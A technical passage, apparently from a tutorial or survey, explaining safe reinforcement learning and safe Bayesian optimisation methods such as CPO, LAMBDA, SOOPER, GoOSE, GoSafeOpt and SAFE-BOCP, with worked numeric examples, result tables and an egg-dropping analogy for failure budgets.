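where x holds the weights of the network and C is the number of unsafe steps in an episode. The cost signal treats 25 steps inside one hazard the same as 25 brief contacts with different ones.

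In Ray and colleagues' experiments with Point and Car, each policy update used a batch of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. Training lasted ten million steps, so each search tried about 333 policies. Thirty episodes give only a rough estimate of the slack. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 40, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 7. A policy with a true average cost of 30 would then appear safe about a quarter of the time.

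### Safe on average, with some very bad runs

As in the cart-pole log, some episodes can be dangerous even when the exact average cost is within the limit. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times that limit. They therefore also report the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100 in this example.

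They trained policies with five standard methods on PointGoal1, a task in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and tested each final policy for 100 episodes. TRPO, SAC and PPO are general learning algorithms. "Lagrangian" means that a method penalises cost with an adjustable weight. FOCOPS also limits expected cost.

| Method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
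| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only constrained policy optimisation (CPO) met the limit on average, and its policies hardly did the task. The worst ten episodes in a hundred accounted for about 1,390 of the 1,900 unsafe steps, while the other ninety averaged about six each. An engineer who watched a few typical episodes would probably have judged the policy very safe.

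### Raising the price of cost

A fixed penalty on unsafe steps is hard to choose. Ray and colleagues point out that the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They maximise f(x) + λs(x), the same function that SafePD uses, and update the price λ after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ − μs(x)),

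where μ is a step size. If the average cost is 65, the slack is −40, and with μ = 0.01 the price rises by 0.4. If the average cost is 15, the price falls by 0.1.

The multiplier λ rises only when the slack is negative, so a search that starts with λ too low has to try unsafe policies before it can correct λ. In the SafePD example, the slack was 1 − x and the best setting for a given λ was x = 2 − λ, so a search that started at λ = 2 approached the limit from the safe side. A Lagrangian search that starts at λ = 0 with μ = 0.5, and finds the best setting for each λ, tries 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. It converges to the constrained optimum at 1, but every query along the way is unsafe. With μ = 1.5 it tries 2, 0.5, 1.25 and 0.875, alternating between unsafe and safe settings.

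Starting with a high penalty would avoid this only if the first policy were already safe, which is usually not guaranteed for a network with random weights.

### CPO: predicting the cost of the next policy

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aimed to keep every policy close to the cost limit during training. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. The new policy's choice of actions may differ from the current policy's by at most a set amount D, averaged over the states that the current policy visits.

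The predictions come from runs of the current policy. A new policy may steer the robot into other states, where those runs provide little information. The second condition keeps the policies similar so that the predictions remain roughly valid. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost can exceed the limit by at most

√(2D) · γA/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. To define A, suppose the robot follows the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one. A is the most that this could change the expected cost from any state.

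With D = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. An episode's discounted cost in Safety Gym cannot exceed 100, so the bound does not restrict the cost in this case. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first policy is safe and the estimates are exact, but they do not use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

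In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on 18 tasks, with three training runs per task. The table gives their results as a percentage of unconstrained PPO's.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

CPO exceeded the limit in nearly all the tasks, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. The Lagrangian methods mostly met the limit by the end of training, but with at least two thirds less reward.

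Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, the number of unsafe steps divided by all steps. A rate of 0.025 corresponds to an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Even a search that exactly meets this standard takes 250,000 unsafe steps over ten million steps. They acknowledge that a long search can also have a low average despite a bad start. They conclude that standard methods without a model or a memory of earlier data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

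### LAMBDA: making the mistakes in a learned simulator

An agent that builds a simulator from its own experience can make many of its mistakes there. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, used this idea in LAMBDA, which repeats four steps:

1. The robot follows the current policy for a real episode and records camera images, actions, rewards and costs.
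2. A neural network learns from all the recordings to predict what happens after each action.
3. The program draws five versions of this model that are plausible given the data, and uses each to simulate sequences of 15 steps. Learned estimates cover the reward and cost beyond that point.
4. The program improves the policy using the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates.

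The high reward estimate encourages the robot to try unfamiliar behaviour, and the high cost estimate makes it cautious. LAMBDA enforces the limit with an augmented Lagrangian, which combines an adjustable Lagrange multiplier with a penalty on the squared violation. The multiplier starts at one millionth. LAMBDA trains on about 12 million simulated steps for each real episode.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks, with five training runs each.

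| Task | Final reward | Final average cost | Unsafe steps per 1,000 in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

The final policies met the limit of 25 in every task, but in five of the six the average training episode exceeded it. In the sixth, PointPush1, the robot hardly learned to push the box, which blocked its view of the goal. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) reserves the term "safe exploration" for methods whose intermediate policies must all be safe too. LAMBDA, by As and colleagues, does not meet that standard, and they left safety during learning as an open question.

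LAMBDA does reduce the total number of unsafe steps, because it learns faster. On PointGoal1 it took about 34,000 unsafe steps in one million, or 34 per thousand. The published scores imply a slightly lower rate for TRPO-Lagrangian, about 28 per thousand, but it trained for ten million steps and so took about 285,000 unsafe ones.

### LB-SGD with 588,400 parameters

Usmanova and colleagues kept LAMBDA's learned model but replaced the augmented Lagrangian with their log barrier. The policy has about 588,400 parameters, so the factor d² in the black-box query limit would be about 350 billion, which makes estimating slopes from test points impractical. The program instead calculates the slopes by differentiating through the learned model, so this experiment is not strictly black-box optimisation.

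The barrier needs a safe starting point, and nobody can write down safe values for half a million weights. Usmanova and colleagues therefore trained the robot first on an easier task with a larger goal area, then used the trained policy as the starting point for a harder task with a smaller goal area. To check that starting point, they ran the policy on the harder task without further training. It stayed within the cost limit but earned less reward. They did this for Point, Car and Doggo, with five training runs each.

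When training on the harder task began, the augmented Lagrangian's average cost quickly rose above the limit on all three robots, while LB-SGD's stayed within it. LB-SGD's final reward was slightly lower, which Usmanova and colleagues attribute to its limited exploration. They also trained CPO separately on each version of the task, for ten million steps with Point and Car and a hundred million with Doggo. CPO's final policies broke the limit in every case.

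The difference between the two versions of LAMBDA comes from how they weight the cost. The gradient of the barrier function is ∇f + (η/s)∇s, where s is the slack, which matches the gradient of a Lagrangian with weight λ = η/s. With η = 0.1, the weight is 0.01 at a slack of 10 and 0.1 at a slack of 1, so it rises before any violation occurs. The augmented Lagrangian starts the harder task with a weight that suited the easier one and has to learn a new value. A deliberately high starting weight might also have kept it safe.

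The theorem does not cover the first stage, where training starts without a known safe policy. Any unsafe learning that a robot needs in order to acquire basic skills can happen there. Usmanova and colleagues also discuss which assumptions hold in the second stage:

- **Accurate readings on average, with rare extreme errors.** This does not hold, because the reward and cost estimates come from neural networks that may be systematically wrong.
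- **Smoothness.** They chose a type of network whose output has no sharp corners.
- **A direction that increases the slack near the boundary.** They cannot guarantee this in general, but consider it satisfied because there is only one constraint. Strictly, the slack must also have a clear slope near the boundary.
- **A safe start.** The test on the harder task supports this, but does not prove it.

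### What model error does to the guarantee

Suppose the model predicts an average cost of 20 for the current policy, but the true value is 28. LB-SGD then calculates a slack of 5 and permits a step that leaves at least 2.5, although the real slack is already −3. More simulated runs would make the estimate of 20 more precise but no closer to 28.

The half-slack rule therefore keeps the policy safe in the simulator, but it protects the real robot only if the model underestimates the cost by no more than the remaining slack. Training can make larger errors more likely, because a search for high reward tends to favour policies whose dangers the model fails to predict. Partly for this reason, As and colleagues use several models. Taking the highest of five cost estimates helps if at least one of them is high enough, but all five may be wrong about a part of the room that the robot has never entered.

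### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

Later methods account for the model's uncertainty in the safety guarantee. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that is optimistic about what it might learn and pessimistic about safety. The paper proves that the agent stays safe during learning if the constraints and the robot's dynamics are regular enough. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) criticises ActSafe for exploring without regard to reward at first, because it may do its task badly in the meantime.

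Their own method, SOOPER, requires a safe but mediocre prior policy, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then switching to the prior policy. If the total reaches the limit, the prior policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose the limit is 25, the robot has already accumulated a cost of 12, and there is no discounting. For one action, the model predicts a further cost of 9 and adds 3 for uncertainty. The total is 24, so the robot may take the action. For an action that leads somewhere less familiar, the model also predicts 9 but adds 6 for uncertainty. The total is 27, so the prior policy takes over.

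Like LAMBDA, SOOPER improves its policy in a learned simulator, but it doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof requires a prior policy that is safe under every plausible model, and known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost. It also requires a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, which raises the same difficulty as the norm bound in SafeOpt.

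The theoretical allowance for uncertainty can be enormous. In the proof, each unit of model uncertainty adds

C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β/σ

to the cost of a step, where C is the larger of the maximum cost and the maximum kernel value, n is the number of state variables and σ is the size of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the factor is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would add about 6 per step and use up a limit of 25 within five steps. The prior policy would then remain in control until the model was extremely accurate.

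In the experiments, SOOPER estimated its uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, so the results support the switching rule more than the theorem. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the physics differed from what the prior policy had learned. They generally used 128 episodes to estimate the average cost and repeated each experiment five times. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every competitor that also stayed within the limit. On PointGoal1, where they trained the prior policy on two million recorded steps, SOOPER again stayed within the limit and outperformed the other methods.

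SOOPER was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions per second to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit and the final reward was roughly twice that of the prior policy. This is much stronger evidence for safety during training than LAMBDA's results, but SOOPER needs a good enough prior policy.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a set of prior policies and uses a sample of possible models to judge whether a policy is safe. Later samples stay within the initial range of models, for which the prior policies are safe. With high probability, the method therefore has at least one certified policy in every episode, though it may have to stop if none of the certified policies would provide enough information.

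### Attempts to remove the worst runs

SOOPER's guarantee still concerns the average cost of a policy. Tetteh and Fleming tried to bring the worst 10% of episodes within the limit as well, using four approaches:

- maximising reward only in states from which the model predicts that the robot can stay safe;
- telling the policy how much of its cost limit remains, and penalising it once the limit is used up;
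- setting the price of cost by the worst recent episodes instead of the average;
- predicting the whole range of possible costs for each action and penalising the upper end.

None of the 17 policies compared on PointGoal1 succeeded. As the penalties increased, the reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130. Evidently, a robot that doesn't head for the goal can still spend a long time inside a hazard.

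The results were much better on simulated running and walking tasks, where the cost counts steps above a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, earned a reward of 2,868 with no unsafe steps in the test episodes. On three of the four running and walking tasks, it kept the worst 10% within the limit in every training run. Their explanation is that a running robot can often be both safe and fast, whereas episodes in crowded navigation tasks are rarely both safe and successful. On PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's test episodes were both.

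They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27, while the cost of the worst episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the reward fell to 6.8 and the cost reached 397. The cost therefore exceeded the limit of 25 even with a single hazard. On each locomotion task, at least one method kept the worst episodes within the limit, but no method did so on any navigation task. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of the frequency of safe and successful episodes from the effects of other differences between the two kinds of task.

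A stricter constraint requires safety at every step, so safe behaviour elsewhere cannot make up for a violation. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* uses this constraint and points out that stopping a trial just before an unsafe state is not enough. A car about to hit a wall keeps moving when the learning program stops, so the program has to intervene while the car can still brake.

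## GoOSE and GoSafeOpt: using the system's state to judge safety

A slack function that measures a car's current distance from a wall is still positive when the car can no longer brake in time. SafeOpt avoids this problem when each query is a complete run from a fixed start, because the slack then covers the whole run. If each query is a single move through an environment, the search also has to check where the system can go next.

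### A small grid with one dead end

Suppose a rover explores a grid of cells one metre wide, moving up, down, left or right. It can drive down any slope, but it may be damaged if it tries to climb more than 0.4 metres in one move. The heights of the cells, in metres, are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

The slack of a move is 0.4 metres minus the climb. Driving from B3 down to C3 has a slack of 1.9 metres, the most of any move the rover can reach. But C3 is a dead end, because leaving it means climbing 1.5 metres to B3 or 1.2 metres to C2.

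In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) exclude such states with two conditions. Let S be the set of states that the rover can already use.

- **Reachability:** a state is reachable if one safe move leads to it from a state in S.
- **Returnability:** a state is returnable if a chain of safe moves leads from it back to S. To find these states, start with S, add every state from which one safe move leads into the set, and repeat until no more states join.

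Let S be the five cells at height 0. C1, C2 and C3 are all reachable. The first pass of the return calculation adds C2, because the climb from there to B2 is only 0.3 metres. The second pass adds C1, because the rover can return through C2 even though the climb straight to B1 is too steep. No later pass adds C3, so the rover must not enter it. The rover cannot get up to A3, although it could drive down from there. The rover can therefore use seven of the nine cells.

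It may enter C1 only once the data show that both climbs on the way back, from C1 to C2 and from C2 to B2, are safe, even if it has never made either of them.

### SafeMDP: exploring without getting stuck

SafeMDP, the method in the 2016 paper, was the first to combine these conditions with SafeOpt's test. It adds a new state to the set only if the state passes the Lipschitz test and is reachable and returnable. The rover then takes the shortest certified route to the most uncertain expander and measures there. The goal is to map the whole region that the rover can explore safely, and there is no score to maximise. SafeMDP assumes that the rover knows which cell each action leads to, so only the safety of the terrain is unknown.

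Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The real rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it drove over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Without expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. These results come from one map, but they show that the safety test and the return condition prevent different failures.

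### GoOSE: learning only what the optimiser needs

Mapping a whole safe region is wasteful if the goal is to find one good setting or one route. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presented GoOSE, a wrapper that makes an ordinary optimiser safe. The optimiser proposes points without regard to safety, and GoOSE checks whether each one is safe to try.

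GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the points that the lower bounds on the slack certify, and the optimistic set contains those that might still turn out to be safe if the slack is as high as its upper bounds allow. Where the system moves between states, both sets also take reachability and returnability into account. The method repeats these steps:

1. The optimiser proposes a point from the optimistic set.
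2. If the point is in the pessimistic set, the optimiser tries it and receives its score.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE looks for certified points where a high enough slack would certify the proposal, or at least a point on the way to it. It measures the slack at the most uncertain of these and updates both sets.
4. GoOSE repeats step 3 until it has certified the proposal or the proposal has dropped out of the optimistic set. In the second case, the optimiser has to propose something else.

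In the SafeOpt example with settings on a line, the Lipschitz constant was 2 and the search had certified every setting up to 0.4. Suppose the score is now a separate function. If the optimiser proposes 0.2, it can try that setting at once, whereas SafeOpt used its next query to extend the safe set from 0.4. If the optimiser proposes 0.6, GoOSE first needs a measurement that could certify it. Certifying 0.6 from 0 requires a slack of 1.2, but the slack at 0 is at most 1.0. Measurements at 0.2 and 0.4 could both certify 0.6, and GoOSE chooses 0.4 because the interval there is wider. In the SafeOpt example, measuring at 0.4 showed a slack of at least 0.5, which certifies settings up to 0.65, so the optimiser can now try 0.6.

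The best setting on that line was 2.0, on the far side of an unsafe gap. If the optimiser proposes it, GoOSE extends the safe set towards the gap until no more settings could be certified as safe, even using the upper bounds, and then rejects the proposal. Like SafeOpt, GoOSE can find only the reachable optimum.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every point GoOSE visits is safe. The limit on the number of slack measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's, but GoOSE uses that many only if the optimiser's proposals require it. Turchetta and colleagues also prove that a deterministic optimiser ends up trying the same points as it would have if it had known the safe set from the start. It therefore keeps any guarantee it had about finding good scores, although GoOSE needs extra measurements.

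### How many measurements GoOSE saves

The first experiments compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions, 40 with one parameter and 10 with two. GoOSE used GP-UCB as its optimiser, and all its slack measurements counted as queries. Its average score approached the reachable optimum sooner than the other methods' scores. The advantage was larger with two parameters, where the safe set has a longer boundary and more of that boundary is irrelevant to the optimum.

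In the other experiments, an agent had to find a safe path to a goal on a grid. On 800 artificial maps, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. The researchers then used height maps from 16 places on Mars, with four start-goal pairs on each. They also tested SEO, a 2018 method by Akifumi Wachi and others that is not guaranteed to find a path even if one exists. The table gives averages relative to SafeMDP.

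| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first safe path | 30% | 38.4% |
| Cost of travel while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per round | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE unsurprisingly needed far fewer measurements than SafeMDP, which cannot use information about a goal. SEO is the harder comparison. GoOSE needed about a fifth fewer measurements than SEO, but the rover had to travel much further. A rover's operators might care more about the distance, and Turchetta and colleagues suggest giving lower priority to targets far from the rover's current position.

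These tests provide little evidence about dead ends, because the safety limit applied equally to both directions of a move and the agent could always go back the way it had come. The main evidence for the return condition is still SafeMDP's crater experiment. The researchers also tuned the model for each Mars map with 1,000 measurements at random locations, which they suggest could come from satellite images, and fixed β at 3.

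SafeMDP and GoOSE both need a finite list of states and simple moves between them. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to continuous motion, such as that of a car, which has to steer to a measurement point and then back to a known safe set. Their method accepts any certified point where the uncertainty is at least ε, because driving to the most uncertain point every time would be inefficient. They prove that it still explores the whole region, and their limit on the number of measurements doesn't depend on grid size. However, the method requires an accurate model of how the car moves and treats only the obstacles as unknown.

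### GoSafeOpt: trying a policy and interrupting it if necessary

All the methods above certify a point before they try it, so they cannot cross an unsafe gap. The problem also affects neural-network policies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the safe policies may form separate regions, and that its method can identify only the region connected to the starting policies.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, point out that SafeOpt assumes nobody can intervene once a controller is running. On a robot, however, a computer usually reads the state many times per second and can switch to another controller. GoSafe uses this to try policies not certified as safe. It first starts safe runs from many different states to learn which states it could recover from, and with which backup policy.

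On a real Furuta pendulum, GoSafe ran 20 ordinary SafeOpt queries, then 100 queries to learn where backups work, and then looked for new regions. It found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never dropped. EIC, which discourages unsafe queries but does not forbid them, found a similar controller in 28 queries with ten failures in one search, and in 18 queries with seven failures in another.

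GoSafe needs a grid of states, which becomes impractical with more than about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) avoids the grid by collecting backups during ordinary safe runs. It alternates between two stages.

1. **Local stage.** Run SafeOpt from the known safe policies. After each run, store every state q′ that the system passed through, together with the policy x′ that it was following.
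2. **Global stage.** Choose the most uncertain policy outside the safe set and start running it. Each time a new state q arrives, check whether some stored pair satisfies ℓ(x′) − K(‖q − q′‖ + J) ≥ 0. If none does, switch to the backup that guarantees the most slack from q. If the run finishes without a switch, the new policy is safe, and the local stage continues from there.

Here ℓ(x′) is the lower bound on the stored policy's slack, K is the most that the slack can change per unit of distance between states, and J is the farthest the state can move between two checks.

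A stored policy works as a backup because of the Markov property, which means what happens next depends only on the current state and the policy. If a whole run was safe, the part after state q′ was safe too, so following the same policy from q′ is safe however the system got there. The Lipschitz constant K extends this to states near q′.

Suppose a stored run has a guaranteed slack of 6 centimetres, K is 2 centimetres per unit of distance and J is 0.5 units. The check passes while the new run is within 2.5 units of the stored state, since 6 − 2 × (2.5 + 0.5) = 0. At one check the distance is 2.2, so the run continues. At the next it is 2.7, so the system switches to the backup, which still guarantees a slack of 6 − 2 × 2.7 = 0.6 centimetres. If the constants are right, the switch never comes too late, because at the previous check the backup had enough slack to cover a move of length J,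 and the state cannot move further than that between checks.

An interrupted policy may still be safe, since GoSafeOpt stopped it only because no stored backup was close enough. GoSafeOpt therefore keeps a list of interrupted policies and the states where it stopped them. After collecting new backups, it checks those states again and may retry the policies.

This lets the search test a policy on the far side of a gap without certifying the policies in between. The test succeeds only if the new policy keeps the system near states that earlier safe runs have visited. If the best policy swings a robot arm through a part of the room where no safe policy has taken it, GoSafeOpt will interrupt that policy every time. The theorem therefore guarantees the global optimum only if the search can discover the region that contains it. Sukhija and colleagues argue that this condition often holds in practice,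 because good policies tend to visit states similar to those visited by other safe policies.

### What GoSafeOpt assumes

GoSafeOpt keeps SafeOpt's assumptions about the seed, the noise and the slack function, and adds several more:

- The system has the Markov property, and the program can measure its full state at short, regular intervals.
- The user knows J and K.
- The program can switch policies at any moment during a run.
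- Every run begins in the same known state. The researchers describe an extension to varying starts, which needs a seed that is safe from all of them.
- The slack is the smallest value of some safety measure during the run, such as the distance to an obstacle.

The last condition excludes limits on total cost. For example, suppose the limit is 25, the new policy has already accumulated a cost of 15, and the backup's run adds another 15. Each part is within the limit, but the total is 30. SOOPER can handle such limits, but it needs a backup policy supplied in advance, while GoSafeOpt collects its own backup policies.

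A larger J makes the check stricter. If the state in the example could move 3 units between checks (J = 3), the backup would need a slack of 6 centimetres even when the new run was exactly at the stored state. With J = 4, the check would fail immediately. GoSafeOpt therefore needs sensors that are fast compared with the system, and the user has to estimate J from a simulator or cautious test runs.

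### Experiments on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. They began in a simulator, where the arm had to reach a target position. The controller had two parameters and the state had six variables, too many for GoSafe. A grid search showed that the safe settings formed separate regions.

Over 20 searches of 200 queries each, SafeOpt hardly improved on its first policy. GoSafeOpt found another region and came within 0.007 of the best score on the grid, well within the tolerance of 0.1. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's queries were safe, which implies about four unsafe queries in 4,000. These occurred in the local stage, so they resulted from SafeOpt's confidence bounds rather than late switches.

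In a second simulated task, the arm had to follow a path, with four parameters to tune. GoSafeOpt made no unsafe queries. EIC reached similar scores but averaged more than 15 unsafe queries per search.

On the real arm, the task was to follow a path close to a wall. The search varied three multipliers for the arm's stiffness between 0 and 1.2, where 1 is the manufacturer's setting, and started each at 0.6. The program received the state 250 times per second and checked 100 times per second whether to switch to the backup. In three searches of 50 queries, the arm never violated the safety limit. In one recorded case, an uncertified policy drove the arm towards the wall and the backup turned it away.

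GoSafeOpt followed the path considerably better than the heuristic-search version of SafeOpt, and neither made any unsafe queries. GoSafeOpt chose a multiplier of 1.2 in two directions, and the resulting controller was more accurate than the manufacturer's.

The real experiment gives limited support for the switching mechanism. The program alternated between up to 20 local queries and up to five global ones, so probably only a minority of the 150 runs involved an uncertified policy. The team could not establish whether the real task had separate safe regions, so the simulator gives clearer evidence that GoSafeOpt can cross a gap between them. They also replaced the formula for the check with two fixed distance limits, a wider one for backups with plenty of slack and a narrower one for the rest. They set these limits and the model's other constants using the simulator and further safe tests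 on the arm, and concede that the theorem's assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

### What each method must know in advance

| | SafeOpt | SafeMDP and GoOSE | GoSafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seed | One or more settings | States that safe moves connect in both directions | One or more policies for a fixed starting state |
| Slack function | Norm bound and Lipschitz constant | The same | The same, and how fast the slack changes between states |
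| How the system moves | Nothing | Where each action leads | How far the state can move between two checks |
| Control during a query | None | None during a single move | Full state measurements and the ability to switch policies |
| Unsafe gaps | Cannot cross them | Cannot cross them | Can cross some of them |

GoOSE doesn't need to know where actions lead when it only tunes settings and doesn't move between states. GoSafeOpt replaces a model of the system's motion with a single number, J. This may make it easier to use, depending mostly on whether the operator can interrupt a query.

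### Queries that nobody can interrupt

When GoSafeOpt starts running an uncertified policy, there is no evidence that the policy is safe. Until the run is complete, safety depends entirely on switching in time. Without the switch, the global stage would be an ordinary unsafe search, and only the local stage, which is SafeOpt, would keep its safety guarantee.

A mealtime insulin injection cannot be interrupted. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin to counteract the sugar from a meal. *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods* (2022) explains that the usual dose calculators rely on values that differ between patients and are hard to determine, so Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization*, search for the right dose for each patient. If a glucose sensor shows that a dose was too high, the insulin is already in the body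 and cannot be removed.

The patient can eat sugar as a kind of backup. Using it as GoSafeOpt does would require knowing that sugar eaten after the sensor's warning always works quickly enough, whatever dose the search tries. Earlier safe doses cannot show this, because none of them required a rescue. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle instead use an interior-point method, related to LB-SGD's log barrier, to ensure before each injection that the dose is safe with high probability.

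Some systems can be stopped safely only in certain states. A drone can cut its motors at any time, but doing so in mid-air causes a crash. Wendl and colleagues criticise MASE, another method for safe exploration, for assuming an emergency stop that works in every state. GoSafeOpt's requirement is weaker, because it needs a working backup only near the states its safe runs have visited.

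## Searches that are allowed some unsafe queries

If nobody can certify a query as safe beforehand or interrupt it, a search can find the edge of the safe region only by sometimes crossing it. The egg-dropping puzzle, a standard exercise in computer science, is the simplest model of a search that is allowed a limited number of failures.

A building has 100 floors. An egg survives a fall from any floor up to some unknown floor and breaks if it falls from any higher one. An egg that survives is undamaged and can be dropped again. The task is to find the highest safe floor with as few drops as possible in the worst case. Each floor corresponds to a setting, each drop to a query and each broken egg to an unsafe query, so the number of eggs is the failure budget.

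### What one more failure is worth

With one egg, the only method that always works is to start at floor 1 and go up one floor at a time. If the search skipped a floor and the egg then broke, there would be no egg left to test the skipped floor. The search may therefore take 100 drops.

With two eggs, the first can skip floors, because the second can search the gap one floor at a time. Suppose the limit is 14 drops. The first drop is from floor 14. If the egg breaks, the 13 remaining drops are enough to test floors 1 to 13 in order. If it survives, 13 drops remain, so the next one can be 13 floors higher, at floor 27, and the one after that 12 floors higher, at floor 39. The method covers 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 floors, while 13 drops would cover only 91.

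With an unlimited supply of eggs, the quickest method is to halve the remaining possibilities with each drop, although every drop may break an egg. Seven drops are enough, because they have 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences of results and there are only 101 possible answers.

The general rule comes from looking at the first drop. Let F(d, k) be the number of floors that d drops and k eggs can cover. If the first egg breaks, d − 1 drops and k − 1 eggs remain for the floors below. If it survives, d − 1 drops and all k eggs remain for the floors above. Therefore

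F(d, k) = F(d − 1, k − 1) + 1 + F(d − 1, k).

The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients, C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k). When d is much larger than k, the last term dominates and is roughly dᵏ/k!. Setting this equal to the number of floors, N, gives d ≈ (k!·N)^(1/k), so a search with k permitted failures needs on the order of N^(1/k) queries.

| Failures allowed | Queries for 100 settings | Queries for 1,000,000 settings |
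|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 14 | 1,414 |
| 3 | 9 | 182 |
| 5 | 7 | 43 |
| No limit | 7 | 20 |

Permitting a second failure saves far more queries than permitting any later one. With 100 settings, five permitted failures are enough to make the search as short as repeated halving.

A real tuning problem is usually harder than the puzzle, which has a single boundary with everything beyond it unsafe. With two parameters, each value of the second may have its own boundary for the first, and two failures are not enough to locate a hundred unrelated boundaries quickly. A noisy system may crash at a setting that worked the day before. Finding the boundary, as in the puzzle, solves the optimisation problem only if the score keeps rising up to that point.

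Stenger and colleagues describe search with a failure budget as falling between safe search and ordinary constrained search. Keeping to the budget is easy, since the search can stop or return to a known safe setting after its last permitted failure, but using the failures well is difficult. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier Bayesian methods with explicit budgets, including that of Marco and colleagues, had no formal safety guarantees.

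### SAFE-BOCP: a margin that widens after each failure

Zhang and colleagues' method, SAFE-BOCP, caps the violation rate by returning to the safe seed when violations become too frequent. It chooses queries as SafeOpt does but adjusts β, the multiplier in the confidence bounds, after every query. This adjustment comes from online conformal prediction, which controls the error rate of a series of predictions by widening the prediction intervals after errors and narrowing them after successes.

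The program keeps a running number, the excess e, and updates it after each query:

e ← e + η(v − a).

Here v is 1 if the query was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size, and a is an internal target slightly stricter than the permitted rate α. The excess e determines β. For e between 0 and 1, β is the number of standard deviations within which a normally distributed value falls with probability e. For example, when e is 0.8, the program uses 80% intervals, so β is 1.28. When e is 1 or above, β is infinite and only the seed counts as safe. When e is below 0, β is 0 and the program uses the model's prediction without a margin.

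For a search of T queries that begins with an excess of e₁, the internal target is

a = [αT − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η] / (T − 1).

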